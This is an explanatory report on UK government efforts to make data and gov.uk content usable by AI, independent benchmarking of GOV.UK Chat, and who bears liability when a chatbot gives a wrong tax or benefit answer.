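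In January 2026, the government published *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), based on a framework from the ODI. The guidelines recommend consistent formats, descriptions of what each dataset contains, and APIs through which other software can request data. Their examples include council tax data from HMRC and live traffic data from the Department for Transport. These datasets are useful to developers but don't explain who can claim a benefit. The guidelines also recommend preparing text such as legislation for search, much as GOV.UK Chat does with gov.uk pages.

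The government counts six of the seven data recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan as delivered, according to Parallel Parliament. Publishing these guidelines was one of the six, but the data won't improve until departments follow them.

GDS is also changing how other software gets information from gov.uk. It designed the existing APIs to supply whole web pages, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why GOV.UK APIs are changing and how you can get involved* (2026). It is now testing GraphQL, a language that lets software request particular pieces of content. For example, an app could request only the eligibility rules for a benefit, if gov.uk stored them separately. In April 2026, GDS said the work was at an early stage.

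A third project concerns legislation and court judgments at The National Archives. GDS and its partners brought together 40 lawyers, officials and engineers to try connecting this material to AI through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model request information from an outside database. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) says early evidence suggested that MCP made the AI's answers considerably better, but GDS published no figures. GDS decided not to build its own legal chatbot straight away because large companies with far bigger budgets were already working on the same problem.

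Better formats would help most with facts that change often, such as payment rates, and with rules that differ between the UK's nations. But gov.uk already explains in plain English that the Sure Start grant isn't available in Scotland, and Qwen3-32B still got it wrong. A labelled fact helps only if the chatbot looks it up, and the government can't make companies do that. Departments would also have to update the web page and the labelled version together, or the two could differ.

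### Independent benchmarks and the official response

Simperl calls investment in independent benchmarks "essential" in the Open Data Institute's press release. The ODI builds such benchmarks, so it stands to benefit. But AI companies and GDS mostly test their own products, and outside researchers are more likely to publish results that embarrass the people who run a chatbot.

A benchmark also needs regular maintenance, and the ODI's reference answers contain mistakes and have gone out of date. It might be better to begin with a few hundred questions on subjects where mistakes have serious consequences, with answers that specialists write and update. Majithia and colleagues hope their work will lead to central benchmarks run by the government. If it did, the evaluators would need to choose their own questions and publish results without ministers' approval, particularly when testing GOV.UK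 Chat.

GDS shares some of the ODI's thinking. After its work with The National Archives, it concluded that the government's biggest opportunity was to develop ways of checking whether AI answers are trustworthy.

The government doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to the ODI's research, although Majithia and colleagues thank staff at GDS and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for their insights. The closest is a minister's written answer on 9 March 2026 about GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, which doesn't mention the ODI. In it, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the team had worked with Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute on safeguards, and that the chatbot had resisted every attempt to get around them in the October 2025 pilot, according to Parallel Parliament. Those safeguards protect against misuse, while the ODI was concerned about wrong answers to ordinary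 questions.

Three weeks later, in *Government Departments* (Lloyd, 2026), she called the government's approach to using language models for public enquiries "careful and evidence led".

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said at the launch event that the UK may be adopting AI faster than it is learning to use it, "particularly when it comes to accountability". He pointed out that the government currently regulates AI through broad principles instead of detailed rules.

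Under the Government Digital Service's (GDS) terms for GOV.UK Chat, users are responsible for checking its answers. Chat is part of the *GOV.UK app*, whose terms also apply. Under those terms, the app doesn't provide advice, and users should get professional or specialist advice before acting on its content. GDS also excludes liability for losses, including lost benefits and losses from negligence. It accepts that it may still be liable for death or injury caused by its negligence, for fraud, and where the law doesn't allow the exclusion.

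Someone who follows a wrong answer about tax normally still owes whatever the law requires. HMRC can sometimes be bound by its own wrong advice, but only if the case passes every test in *ADML1300*, part of a manual for its staff. The table applies five of these tests to someone who gave a house to their sister after GOV.UK Chat wrongly told them there would be no capital gains tax.

| HMRC's test | The person who gave away the house |
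|---|---|
| They made it clear that they wanted fully considered advice, and what it was for | Probably not, if they typed a short question |
| They gave all the relevant information | Unlikely in a short question |
| HMRC's advice was clear and unqualified | The answer may have been clear, but the terms warn of mistakes, and GDS runs the chatbot, not HMRC |
| They acted because of the advice | Possibly |
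| They would be worse off if HMRC applied the correct law | Possibly, if they would otherwise have kept the house |

The person would probably fail at least one test. Even with a stronger case, they would usually have to ask the High Court to review HMRC's decision, because HMRC's guidance isn't law and the tax tribunal doesn't normally enforce it, according to Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance*.

They might have more success avoiding a penalty, which is separate from the tax itself. Tax Journal's *Krason careless conduct* explains that whether a mistake was careless depends on what a responsible person with the same experience would have done in that situation. Someone who read the linked gov.uk page and misunderstood it would probably have a better argument than someone who read only the chatbot's first line. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, which would at least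 show what it said. It also suggests that people on low incomes who need advice see whether the charity TaxAid can help.

An answer from ChatGPT or another company's chatbot gives a taxpayer even less protection against HMRC, because the tests apply only to HMRC's own advice. GDS also excludes liability for other companies' products that reuse content from its app. Anyone seeking compensation would have to claim it from the AI company under its terms of use and the general law.

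The tax tribunal's cases involving AI have concerned a different problem. Cattell's *AI at the tax tribunal* describes one from 2023, in which Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty for not telling HMRC about capital gains tax on a property. She supported her appeal with summaries of nine earlier cases, which turned out to be fictitious. Her case doesn't establish whether someone who believed a chatbot's wrong answer about the tax itself would have a reasonable excuse.
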